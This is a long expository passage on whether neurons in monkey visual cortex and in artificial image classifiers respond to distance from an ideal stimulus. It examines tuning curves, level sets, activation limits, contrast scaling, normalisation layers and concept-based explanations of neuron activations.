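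In the study of level sets, Wang and Ponce drew contours on these maps at 21 response levels. Around an isolated peak, the contours are closed loops even at fairly low levels. When several peaks have similar heights, the contours break into separate pieces near the top. For each map, they recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. This level tended to be lower at later stages of processing. Its rank correlation with depth was −0.59 in the classifier and −0.57 across 90 maps from visual cortex. So isolated peaks were more common in IT, and irregular landscapes with several peaks were more common in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

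One IT neuron's optimised image contained a round, reddish-pink object. Images along the contour at 80% of the neuron's maximum response showed a similar round object in nearly every hue. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, so its response depended little on colour. Most contours could not be described this simply.

Bell-shaped tuning around an optimised image is weak evidence that a neuron responds to distance from an ideal stimulus, because the response near any peak is no higher than at the peak itself. A neuron with three unrelated kinds of preferred image has a bell-shaped curve around each peak. A neuron whose response falls ten times as fast in one direction as in another also has bell-shaped curves in both directions.

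Keeping the codes at a fixed length can even produce a bell where none would otherwise exist. If a neuron's response were a weighted sum of the numbers in the code, then among codes of equal length it would be proportional to the cosine of the angle between the code and the weights. The map would show a single peak with circular contours, although the response would keep rising as the code grew longer. The width of the bell can help rule this out, because a cosine falls to half its maximum at 60 degrees, so a much narrower bell requires something other than a weighted sum.

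If a neuron's response falls off equally in many directions from its peak, that is better evidence that the neuron responds to distance from an ideal stimulus than the peak alone, because a peak can exist without equal fall-off. Separate peaks are good evidence against the claim, because having one peak doesn't imply having others.

### Straight lines through a peak in monkey cortex

In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) measured tuning along straight lines in the code space of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet that makes realistic pictures of objects. A response that is a weighted sum of the code's values cannot be bell-shaped along such a line.

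The researchers recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of four macaques. Most recordings combined the activity of several nearby neurons. At each site, the researchers first used an evolutionary search to look for the BigGAN image that produced the highest firing rate. They then moved away from the search's final image along 10 to 20 lines at right angles to one another. Some lines mainly changed the kind of object in the picture, and others changed properties such as its pose or size. Each line had nine images, at LPIPS distances of up to 0.4 on either side of the starting image. The monkeys saw each image five to seven times.

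Wang and Ponce called a tuning curve bell-shaped if it had one peak inside the tested range, and ramp-shaped if it rose or fell throughout that range. They analysed 1,088 lines, 445 of which showed significant tuning. The table separates searches that raised the firing rate strongly from those that did not. The paper's totals for these two groups add up to 1,096, eight more than its overall figure of 1,088.

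| | After a successful search | After an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|
| Lines tested | 660 | 436 |
| Lines with significant tuning | 342 (52%) | 103 (24%) |
| Bell-shaped, among tuned lines | 178 (52%) | 26 (25%) |
| Ramp-shaped, among tuned lines | 41 (12%) | 37 (36%) |
| Neither, among tuned lines | 123 (36%) | 40 (39%) |
| Highest response at the starting image, among tuned lines | 86 (25%) | 7 (7%) |

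The shape of a tuning curve depends partly on where the measurement starts. Most lines cross the peak and produce a bell-shaped curve if the search ends near it, but more of them produce a ramp if the search ends on a slope. Even after successful searches, only a quarter of the tuned curves had their highest response at the starting image. Many of these searches may have ended close to a peak without reaching it, although noise in the recordings would also shift the measured peak.

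Under the distance claim, responses should fall equally in all directions from a site's peak. The LPIPS distances were the same along every line, so all the lines from one peak should give the same curve. But in the table, 318 of the 660 lines (48%) tested after successful searches showed no significant tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the claim if the tuned and untuned lines came from the same sites, but less so if the untuned lines came mostly from sites with noisy recordings. Comparing lines within each site would show which is the case.

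*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that some neurons in area V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, respond according to an image's similarity to both their most and least activating images. Two images equally similar to the most activating one can therefore produce different responses, which could be another cause of unequal fall-off in V4.

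In a separate experiment with two of the monkeys, Wang and Ponce used each site's responses to guide two searches at once, one using DeePSim and one using BigGAN. For one IT site, DeePSim produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN a bird-like creature on grass. The final images produced similar firing rates, and the curve of the bird's neck resembled the curved surface. But across 154 pairs, the two best images for a site, compared as whole images, were barely more similar than images from different sites, with average similarities of 0.414 and 0.397 in a late layer of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

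Wang and Ponce propose that these neurons respond to local patterns that can occur in very different pictures. If so, a distance between whole images is the wrong measure, because it includes differences in the grass and the rest of the bird. A distance that covers only the relevant pattern might predict the responses better.

The choice of generator also affects where a peak appears to be. When the researchers used both generators to search for images that activate units in artificial networks, DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer. A bell-shaped curve along a line in BigGAN's image space therefore does not show that a neuron has a peak among all possible images.

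### Ramp-shaped tuning in face cells

The most influential evidence for ramps comes from IT neurons that respond mainly to faces. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) described each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some dimensions describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe appearance, such as skin texture. They found that each cell's firing rate was proportional to the face's position along a single axis in this space.

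*Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes this axis code as

r = c·f + c₀,

where r is the cell's response, f the list of the face's features, c the cell's preferred axis and c₀ a constant. This is a weighted sum with a bias, so it has no peak. Changes at right angles to the axis have no effect on the response. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size, which would not respond to a change in the shape of the lips.

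The axis code is often contrasted with an exemplar code, in which a neuron responds to one particular individual. *Simple and complex cells revisited* gives the example of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that respond to very different pictures of the same celebrity and sometimes even to the person's written name. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that the paper "cracked the code" for recognising faces. They call the idea of a single neuron for each face a straw man, since researchers had long proposed that many neurons together represent faces. Evidence against one neuron per face is also not evidence against tuning based on distance from a preferred face, because a neuron with broad, bell-shaped tuning of this kind would respond to many other faces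 as well.

Wang and Ponce's 2026 results suggest that a face cell's ramp could be one side of a bell whose peak lies beyond the tested faces. Suppose a cell's response is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 and a peak 8 units along its axis, while the tested faces lie between −3 and 3. As a face moves from −3 to 3 along the axis, the response keeps rising, from 0.09 to 0.61 of its maximum. Moving 3 units sideways from the middle of the range lowers it only from 0.28 to 0.23, a drop that a noisy recording could easily miss. The cell would therefore appear to have an axis code, even though its response depends only on distance from the peak.

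This shows only that face cells could have peaks. Wang and Ponce did not repeat Chang and Tsao's experiment, and many of their ramps followed searches that had failed to find a strongly activating image. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need to test faces extreme enough to pass the supposed peak, or sideways changes large enough to produce a clear drop in response.

Later recordings make it harder to describe a face cell by either one axis or one ideal. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes how face cells respond to both faces and other objects, using features from a layer of AlexNet. The axes that best predicted the cells' responses to objects were uncorrelated with those for faces. Just after a face appeared, a cell's axis for faces was similar to its axis for objects, but about 100 milliseconds after the face appeared, it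 switched to a different one. An ideal stimulus for such a cell would have to change within a fraction of a second. Neurons in an ordinary image classifier can't switch in this way, because each gives only one response per image.

### The curvature of level sets

Level sets would also be flat planes under the axis code and spheres around the ideal under the distance claim.

*Understanding neurons using response geometry* describes how to measure changes in a neuron's response across a two-dimensional slice through image space. One axis runs from plain grey, at the origin, towards the neuron's preferred image, and the other adds a different pattern. If the neuron responds to distance from an ideal image, the contours of equal response between the origin and the ideal should bend away from the origin, which is called outward curvature. These contours would be slices of spheres centred on the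 ideal. A sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction, so the contours should bend equally in all slices and more sharply nearer the ideal.

Outward curvature alone does not imply a peak. Suppose an image contains an amount p of the preferred pattern and an amount q of another pattern, and the response is p − q²/2. Every contour bends away from the origin, but the response keeps rising as p increases, so the neuron has no ideal amount of the preferred pattern.

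Contours that curve inward, towards the origin, count against the distance claim. Complex cells typically have such contours. These are neurons in V1 that respond to an edge at a certain orientation even if its light and dark sides shift. Suppose p and q are the strengths of two patterns that differ only by such a shift, and the response is √(p² + q²). The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce a response of 1, while an equal blend of them, (0.5, 0.5), produces 0.71. The contours are circles around the origin, and all images on the same circle produce the same response, so none of them is the single ideal.

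In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020), Dylan Paiton and colleagues measured curvature across many units and image slices. In a sparse coding network, units inhibit one another so that only a few respond strongly to any image. The researchers found that outward curvature was a general property of this network. They also linked it to robustness, since an adversary had to change an image more to make a classifier equally confident in a wrong answer. *FP-nets as novel deep networks inspired by vision* applies the same measurement to deep classifiers to quantify "hyperselectivity", or how quickly a unit's response drops as an image moves away from the unit's optimal stimulus.

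In a standard classifier, a neuron's level sets are flat in the space of its own inputs. Earlier layers can curve them in the space of images, so researchers have to measure the curvature for each neuron.

Neurons within V1 can differ in how their responses change with the stimulus. Wang and Ponce describe a 2012 experiment in which Gregory Horwitz and Charles Hass searched for the level sets of individual V1 neurons, which are sets of colours that produce equal responses. Each colour was a point in a three-dimensional space based on the activity of the eye's three types of cone. Some neurons had flat level sets, as a weighted sum would, while others had level sets shaped like ellipsoids or cups.

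## Limits on the response: floor, ceiling and exaggerated inputs

A neuron's response can fall off smoothly around a peak, but the activation function may limit how low or high the response can go. Once the response reaches a limit, images at different distances from the supposed ideal can get the same response. If there is no upper limit, the neuron may have no ideal stimulus, because exaggerating an image that already gets a strong response can raise the response further.

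### Zero and below

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whether its total is −0.1 or −100, so its response contains no information about distance among the images that leave it inactive. If a fur neuron is active for 5% of photographs, its output is the same for the other 95%. The distance claim still implies that every inactive photograph is farther from the ideal than every active one, so a single inactive photograph that is closer than an active one would refute it.

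Many newer networks use smoother activation functions. *Gaussian Error Linear Units*, published in 2016, introduced the GELU, which multiplies the total z by Φ(z), the probability that a random number from a standard normal distribution is below z. The SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z instead. Both functions almost equal ReLU when z is large and positive, but as z falls below zero, their output dips below zero and then returns towards it.

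The slope of the GELU is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, where the total is about −0.75 and the activation is about −0.17. For the SiLU, *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a minimum of about −0.28 at a total of about −1.28.

| Total | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
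|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| −1.28 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |

Suppose a GELU neuron's total is exactly 2 − d, where d is the image's distance from an ideal. An image at distance 2.75 produces an activation of −0.17, and one at distance 5 produces −0.004. The farther image has the higher activation, so the distance claim is false for the activation even though it is true for the total.

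The reversal is small but could affect many images. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) treats totals as roughly standard normal, especially in networks with batch normalisation. Under that assumption, 23% of a GELU neuron's totals lie below the bottom of its dip, compared with 10% for a SiLU neuron. Also, the images that activate either kind of neuron least are not the ones with the lowest totals. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording the total instead of the activation.

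### A ceiling marks a region

A sigmoid neuron's response approaches 1 without reaching it, so in exact arithmetic a better image always scores slightly higher. A total of 10 already gives 0.99995, and in the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, the response rounds to exactly 1 for any total above about 17, so the differences disappear.

Suppose a neuron's total is 10 − d, where d is the distance from the ideal image, and its activation function caps the response at 6. Every image within a distance of 4 from the ideal then gets a response of 6. These images form a ball, but we can't locate its centre from their responses because they are all equal. If the total is a weighted sum instead, the images at the cap fill the whole region beyond a flat plane, which has no centre. Both neurons have the same top response, so we can't tell from it whether an ideal exists.

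A classifier's confidence has a similar ceiling. To turn the class scores into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function,

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σ exp(fᵣ),

where fₖ is the score for class k and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, scores of 10 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.995%, and scores of 20 and 0 give it almost exactly 100%. Confidence also depends on the gap between scores. A "cat" probability can rise because the cat score went up or because the dog score went down, so it does not measure one neuron's response.

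### Raising the contrast

If a pixel value of zero means grey, multiplying all pixel values by a number c above 1 raises the image's contrast. (If zero means black, it also brightens the image.) In a ReLU network without biases, this multiplies every activation by c. The proof goes through the network one operation at a time:

1. A weighted sum of inputs multiplied by c is c times the original sum, because w·(ch) = c(w·h).
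2. For positive c, the numbers cz and z have the same sign, so max(0, cz) = c max(0, z).
3. The average or maximum of several values, each multiplied by c, is c times the original. So is the result of a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

Multiplying the input by c therefore multiplies the output of every layer by c, so f(cx) = c f(x) for every neuron f, image x and positive c. Geng, Ye and colleagues give this proof for image classifiers in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022). *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) contains the same result for networks that remove noise from images.

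For example, a neuron that computes relu(2 relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂)) outputs 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 for the input (3, 1) and 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 for the input (6, 2).

If x* were the ideal image of such a neuron, with a positive response, 2x* would produce twice the response. So without a limit on contrast, no best image exists. The formula also splits the response into two factors,

f(x) = |x| f(x/|x|),

where |x| is the image's length and x/|x| is the same pattern rescaled to length 1. A high response can come from a good pattern or merely from a strong one. Among images of equal length, only the pattern matters, and a best pattern can exist.

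With limits on pixel values there is again a best image, x*, but the limits determine which image it is. At least one pixel of x* must be at its limit, because otherwise raising the contrast slightly would increase the response. If zero lies within the allowed range, doubling the limits doubles every pixel value in x*.

The distance claim can also fail for valid images when their contrast changes. Suppose a neuron takes two pixels, each between 0 and 1, with weights 0.8 and −0.3. Its best image is (1, 0), with a response of 0.8. The white image (1, 1) produces 0.5 and the grey image (0.5, 0.5) produces only 0.25, although grey is closer to the best image (0.71 away, compared with 1 for white). Under pixel distance, the claim fails in the same way for any bias-free ReLU network when raising the contrast of an image with a positive response moves it away from x*. Measuring the angle between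 images instead doesn't help, because grey and white are at the same angle from the best image but produce different responses.

### What biases change

Most classifiers have biases, which make it possible for a response to peak and then fall as the input grows. The tent described earlier, relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2), needs biases of −1 and −2 in its first layer. Its response is highest at x = 1, and doubling that input reduces the response to zero.

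Biases don't guarantee a peak, though. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that as an image's contrast increases indefinitely, a neuron's response eventually follows a straight line. A ReLU network divides the space of images into finitely many convex regions, and within each region a neuron's total is v·x + a, with fixed v and a. Multiplying an image x by a growing factor c moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex, and it must eventually stay in one, because there are finitely many. From then on the total is c(v·x) + a, which rises forever, falls forever or stays constant as c grows. If it rises in even one direction, the neuron has no ideal image.

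Geng and colleagues measured how much biases matter in practice. They trained networks with and without them, multiplied the pixel values of the test images by numbers below 1 and recorded the accuracy.

| Network and data | Biases | Pixels × 1 | × 0.25 | × 0.1 | × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Yes | 75.37% | 66.72% | 47.27% | 0.21% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No | 73.82% | 73.82% | 73.82% | 73.82% |
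| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 67.62% | 19.86% | 4.16% | 1.01% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | No | 67.33% | 67.33% | 67.33% | 67.33% |

The constant accuracies follow from the proof, because all the class scores shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Accuracy falls in ordinary networks because the biases dominate once the image becomes faint. Geng and colleagues did not test contrast above the normal level, which is more relevant to whether a neuron has an ideal stimulus. Higher contrast alone could explain some of the margin by which synthetic images outscore photographs.

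GELU networks don't follow the proportional rule exactly, even without biases. Doubling the total from 1 to 2 raises the activation from 0.84 to 1.95, a factor of 2.3. But GELU almost equals ReLU when totals are far from zero, so at high contrast a positive response becomes nearly proportional and keeps growing without limit.

### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, subtracts a mean μ from each value, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned shift β:

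γ(z − μ)/σ + β.

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored values, so the formula only multiplies by a constant and adds another. This is equivalent to changing the weights and bias, and it sets no ceiling on the response. *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants* (2018) notes that β makes a separate bias unnecessary.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) describes a version of batch normalization without the mean μ and the shift β. A trained network that uses it satisfies f(cx) = c f(x) if its other layers do. The rule fails during training because the batch's standard deviation grows in proportion to the contrast, so dividing by it cancels the change.

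Layer normalisation differs because it computes the mean and standard deviation from the activations for the current image, even after training. Suppose a layer's three activations are 1, 2 and 6. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 2.16, so the normalised values are −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If higher contrast doubles the activations to 2, 4 and 12, the mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalised values stay the same.

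The squares of n normalised values always add up to n, so every image produces a vector of the same length. The earlier algebra for inputs of equal length therefore applies, and a weighted sum falls steadily as the vector gets farther from the weights. Normalisation thus restores a maximum response, because the length can no longer keep growing. In the example, a neuron in the next layer that receives only the third value gets at most 1.41, which it reaches when the other two values are equal and lower.

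The ideal is a list of normalised activations, and many images may correspond to it. If the layers before the normalisation have no biases, changing an image's contrast doesn't change the response, so all higher- and lower-contrast copies of the best image produce the same response as the original. Biases in those layers affect the response at low contrast, but their effect shrinks as contrast rises.

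*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies the same effect on a network's final output. It proves that some training sets make the output of infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU-like activation functions grow without limit. Adding one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output within a fixed bound for any training set, though the bound depends on training. Both results concern the average over random starting weights. The paper also shows that no single bound holds for every network that fits the training data perfectly.

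They then trained small networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the networks without layer normalisation continued the last trend in a straight line, and those with it levelled off. The levelling off gives the response a ceiling but does not show how the response changes below it.

### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues used their result about rays to study a classifier's confidence. Their theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with a linear output layer, including convolutional and residual ones. It assumes that pixel values can grow without limit and, as a weak condition, that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the outermost regions. For almost every image x, the softmax probability of some class then approaches 100% as x is multiplied by a larger and larger c. The class scores eventually become straight lines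 in c with different slopes, so the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps widening.

To test this, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images, because their pixel values are limited. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the multiplied noise to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 network gave high confidence to nearly white images.

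*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to inputs where only one part grows, by treating the fixed part as a bias. The same argument would cover a photograph in which one patch keeps getting brighter.

This overconfidence is compatible with the distance claim, because output neurons that satisfy the claim exactly can produce it too. Suppose two output neurons have ideals at 0 and 1 on a line, and each one's score is minus the squared distance from its ideal. At x = 100 the scores are −10,000 and −9,801. Both are extremely low, but the gap of 199 makes the classifier almost certain of the second class. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis networks, which also measure distance, behave in the opposite way. Far from every centre, all their Gaussian units output almost zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. The difference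 depends on the shape of the response curve and not just on whether the units measure distance.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 64 hidden units to compute x² from inputs between −3 and 3, and measured the output itself instead of a softmax probability. Beyond that range, the ReLU network's output continued in straight lines, and the sigmoid network's levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A GELU network's output grew in both directions, reaching about 1,100 on one side and 1,180 on the other at a distance of 200 from zero, where the correct answer is 40,000. Each GELU unit levels off on one side, but some units have positive weights and others negative ones, so different units keep growing on each side. In a further test, the output grew in both directions for 14 of 15 GELU networks.

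Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks' outputs tended towards a constant as images became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. The trend appeared across eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers, and for several training objectives. The less familiar images included rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches of ImageNet objects.

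Kang and colleagues traced the trend to the size of the activations. The weights in later layers mostly respond to a few directions in which the training images vary. Unfamiliar images produce activations that lie partly outside those directions, so the weighted sums shrink from layer to layer and the biases determine the output. They found a similar pattern in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. In 2025, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reported that unfamiliar images tend to give activations closer to the origin than familiar ones.

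Outputs sometimes move away from the constant instead. This happened with images designed to fool a digit classifier, which also produced larger activations. The outputs of a network that estimated age from faces moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but away from it when Kang and colleagues added scattered bright and dark pixels. They suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages.

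The two findings can hold for the same network because they concern different changes. Hein and colleagues fix the pattern and let the input's length grow without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern, and their theoretical analysis limits the input's length to 1. In a bias-free network, the response is the input's length times a score for its pattern. Suppose a familiar pattern scores 5 and an unfamiliar one scores 0.1. At length 1 the unfamiliar image gets a response of 0.1, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but at length 100 it gets 10, twice the familiar image's response at length 1.

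The 2018 paper contains signs of both effects. Before scaling, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 95% on its own test images and between 73% and 80% on other collections of photographs. Confidence was high on almost all the noise only after scaling.

Rocha and colleagues also conclude that the findings are compatible, but for a different reason. They point out that softmax probabilities can't grow without limit and that normalisation layers keep activations bounded. Neither fact seems enough to reconcile the findings. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about softmax probabilities, which can approach 100% without leaving their range, and Kang and colleagues saw the drift in networks without normalisation too.

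Activations shrink as images become stranger, but this shrinkage depends on distance from the training data as a whole and describes entire layers, so it doesn't show that a single neuron responds to distance from its ideal stimulus. The constant that the outputs drift toward is also above the minimum. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class a probability of 10%, while a clear photograph of a truck may get a "cat" probability of nearly zero. If the stranger images are farther from the ideal cat than the truck is, the distance claim implies that their cat probability should end up lower than the truck's, but it ends up higher.

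### Consequences for the distance claim

How much each limit weakens the claim depends on which images the claim is meant to cover. Ordinary photographs have limited pixel values, so the cases with unlimited contrast refute the claim only if it is meant to cover all possible inputs.

| Case | Effect on the distance claim |
|---|---|
| ReLU floor | Restricts it to images with a positive response |
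| GELU or SiLU dip | Restricts it to totals above −0.75 or −1.28, and refutes it if images on both sides of the dip count |
| Exact ceiling | Refutes a unique ideal, but distance may still determine responses below the ceiling |
| ReLU without biases, unlimited contrast | Refutes it, because no best image exists |
| ReLU without biases, images of equal length | Compatible with it |
| Biases or batch normalisation, unlimited contrast | Refutes it if the response rises without end in any direction |
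| Pixel limits | Compatible with it, though the ideal may depend on the limits |
| Layer normalisation after layers without biases | Refutes a unique ideal unless copies that differ only in contrast count as one image |
| Growing confidence far from the training data | Compatible with it, because confidence compares several neurons |
| Drift towards a constant | Restricts it to fairly familiar images if strangeness counts as distance |

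## What middle and low responses say about a neuron

If a neuron's activation measures closeness to an ideal image, photographs with middling activations should partly match that image, and photographs with low activations should match it poorly. For example, photographs that moderately activate a fur neuron should contain something like fur, and no separate feature should lower the neuron's activation.

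### How much depends on the highest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on a classifier comes from the images that activate it most. They counted each channel of a ResNet-50 as one neuron. For one channel at a time, they set all the activations to zero and recorded how the network's answers changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The neuron's impact on a single image is

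I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2.

For each image, ΔAcc is a score divided by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if removing the neuron turns a correct answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 otherwise. ΔL is the image's loss with the neuron minus its loss without the neuron, divided by the total loss over all images. The loss is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

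Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and has a total loss of 50. Removing a neuron makes one correct answer wrong and raises that image's loss from 0.5 to 1.5. Then ΔAcc is 1/80, or 0.0125, ΔL is −1/50, or −0.02, and the impact is about 0.016.

Oikarinen and Weng ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated what share of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the highest-ranked images. The table gives averages over channels.

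| Highest-activating images | First layer | Last stage | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images has more than eight times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that together they account for about 0.25% of the total impact. MILAN, an earlier method for generating descriptions of neurons, uses only these 15 images.

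The distance claim is not about how much a network relies on each level of activation, so these figures don't contradict it. But they make an error about it more serious, because if middling activations can't be predicted from the ideal image, that image leaves most of the neuron's effect unexplained.

Setting activations to zero may overstate the importance of ordinary images. Suppose a channel averages 0.9 on photographs of fur and 0.5 on everything else. The value 0.5 doesn't distinguish one ordinary photograph from another, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it can change the network's output. Replacing each activation with the channel's overall average would avoid most of this problem, and Oikarinen and Weng do so in a different test. Ignoring the signs of the changes in loss also lets small, accidental changes add up over thousands of images.

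### Describing the whole range with several concepts

To describe a neuron's middling activations as well as its highest ones, Oikarinen and Weng predict the activation from a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

P(c|x) is the probability that concept c, such as "dog", is in image x. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted SigLIP's scores to agree with ImageNet's labels and their broader categories.

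For each neuron, a regression that favours using few concepts first assigns a weight to every concept in a long list. A search then builds a short description one concept at a time, adding whichever of the ten highest-weighted remaining concepts improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would add little. The regression uses images from the whole range of activations.

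They tested the descriptions on images not used in the fitting, with a different SigLIP model estimating the probabilities. In one test, they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed on each image. A score of 1 means the replacement did not change the loss, and a score of 0 means it did no better than substituting the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored more than three times as high as earlier methods, which gave each neuron a single description based mainly on its highest activations.

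In the last stage of the network, channel 140 responds to birds throughout most of its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Channel 136 responds most to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dog-like animals. Birds that moderately activate channel 140 could be partial matches to an ideal bird, but a dog is not obviously a partial match to a ski slope. The dogs may have been standing in snow, though, since ImageNet contains huskies and dog sleds. Ruling this out would require checking whether dogs on grass activate channel 136 just as much.

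In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues proposed clustered compositional explanations, which describe different ranges of a neuron's activation with different concepts instead of using one sum of concepts for all of them. Related concepts in neighbouring ranges, such as two kinds of bird, would be compatible with the distance claim, but unrelated concepts would count against it.

A defender of the claim can still restate a weighted sum of concepts as a distance. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 times the probability of snow plus 2 times the probability of a dog. Its ideal image contains both and produces an activation of 7.

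| Image | Activation | Straight-line distance from the ideal | Weighted city-block distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in snow | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow only | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog only | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.41 | 7 |

Straight-line distance doesn't determine the activation, because snow alone and a dog alone are equally far from the ideal but produce different activations. The distance in the last column adds 5 for missing snow and 2 for a missing dog, and the activation is always 7 minus this distance. Any weighted sum of probabilities can be written this way, as its maximum minus a distance. Every probability is between 0 and 1, so the sum always reaches its maximum at some combination of 0s and 1s, and the distance is measured from there.

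But this distance uses only the neuron's own weights, so it can't predict anything that the weighted sum doesn't. The ideal isn't unique, since every image that certainly contains both a dog and snow is at distance zero. A dog on a lawn now counts as a "partial match", but only because the ideal was extended to include dogs. The restatement does predict that adding a dog to a snow scene should raise the activation, which a picture of a ski slope would not suggest. The weighted sum predicts this too, so if the activation doesn't rise, both are wrong.

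### Neurons that a second feature suppresses

The best evidence about low responses comes from visual cortex, where an image can push a neuron's firing below its raised baseline. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, with two macaques for each area. The monkeys saw 15 images per trial of about two seconds, and 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session. The researchers measured each neuron's baseline during the 300 milliseconds of plain grey before the images began.

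They then built a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network model that predicts its response to any image. Each V4 twin predicts its neuron's firing from a weighted sum of the activations in a middle layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, whose own weights stayed fixed. The researchers kept a twin only if its predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to new images. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4, about half of those recorded.

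The researchers used the twins to rank 1.2 million photographs for every neuron. Some neurons were sparse, responding strongly to a few images and staying near their baseline for the rest. Others had graded responses on both sides of the baseline. Neurons varied continuously between these extremes, and the researchers divided them, for convenience, at a skewness of 2, where skewness measures how lopsided a neuron's responses are. Most neurons in both areas fell on the non-sparse side.

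For the non-sparse neurons, the least activating images were about as similar to one another as the most activating images were, as measured by DreamSim. A V4 neuron might respond most to a certain curved contour and least to a particular texture. In V1, the least activating images differed from the most activating ones in orientation, fineness of pattern, or texture. The researchers saw no consistent relationship between the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it.

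The recordings support the rankings. Real non-sparse neurons usually responded below their baseline to the test image that a twin predicted would produce their lowest response. For sparse neurons, the image predicted to be lowest could rank almost anywhere among the real responses, because those responses were nearly all the same. Separately trained models also gave similar predictions of which images were most and least activating. Recordings from eight mice showed similar results in V1 and two neighbouring areas.

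eLife published the revised paper in June 2026 and, in its assessment, called the results a "fundamental advance" and the evidence for dual-feature selectivity "compelling". It also praised the use of models to generate hypotheses that would be hard to discover by experiment alone. The evidence is weaker on how closely the responses follow a straight line between the two features, which the assessment does not cover.

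### Whether a low response is just a poor match

The similarity among the least activating images doesn't by itself refute the distance claim. The researchers gave all the images the same length within the neuron's receptive field, and among images of equal length, the farthest from an ideal x* in pixel distance is its negative, −x*, with light and dark reversed. A neuron that responded to pixel distance from x* would therefore also have least activating images that resemble one another.

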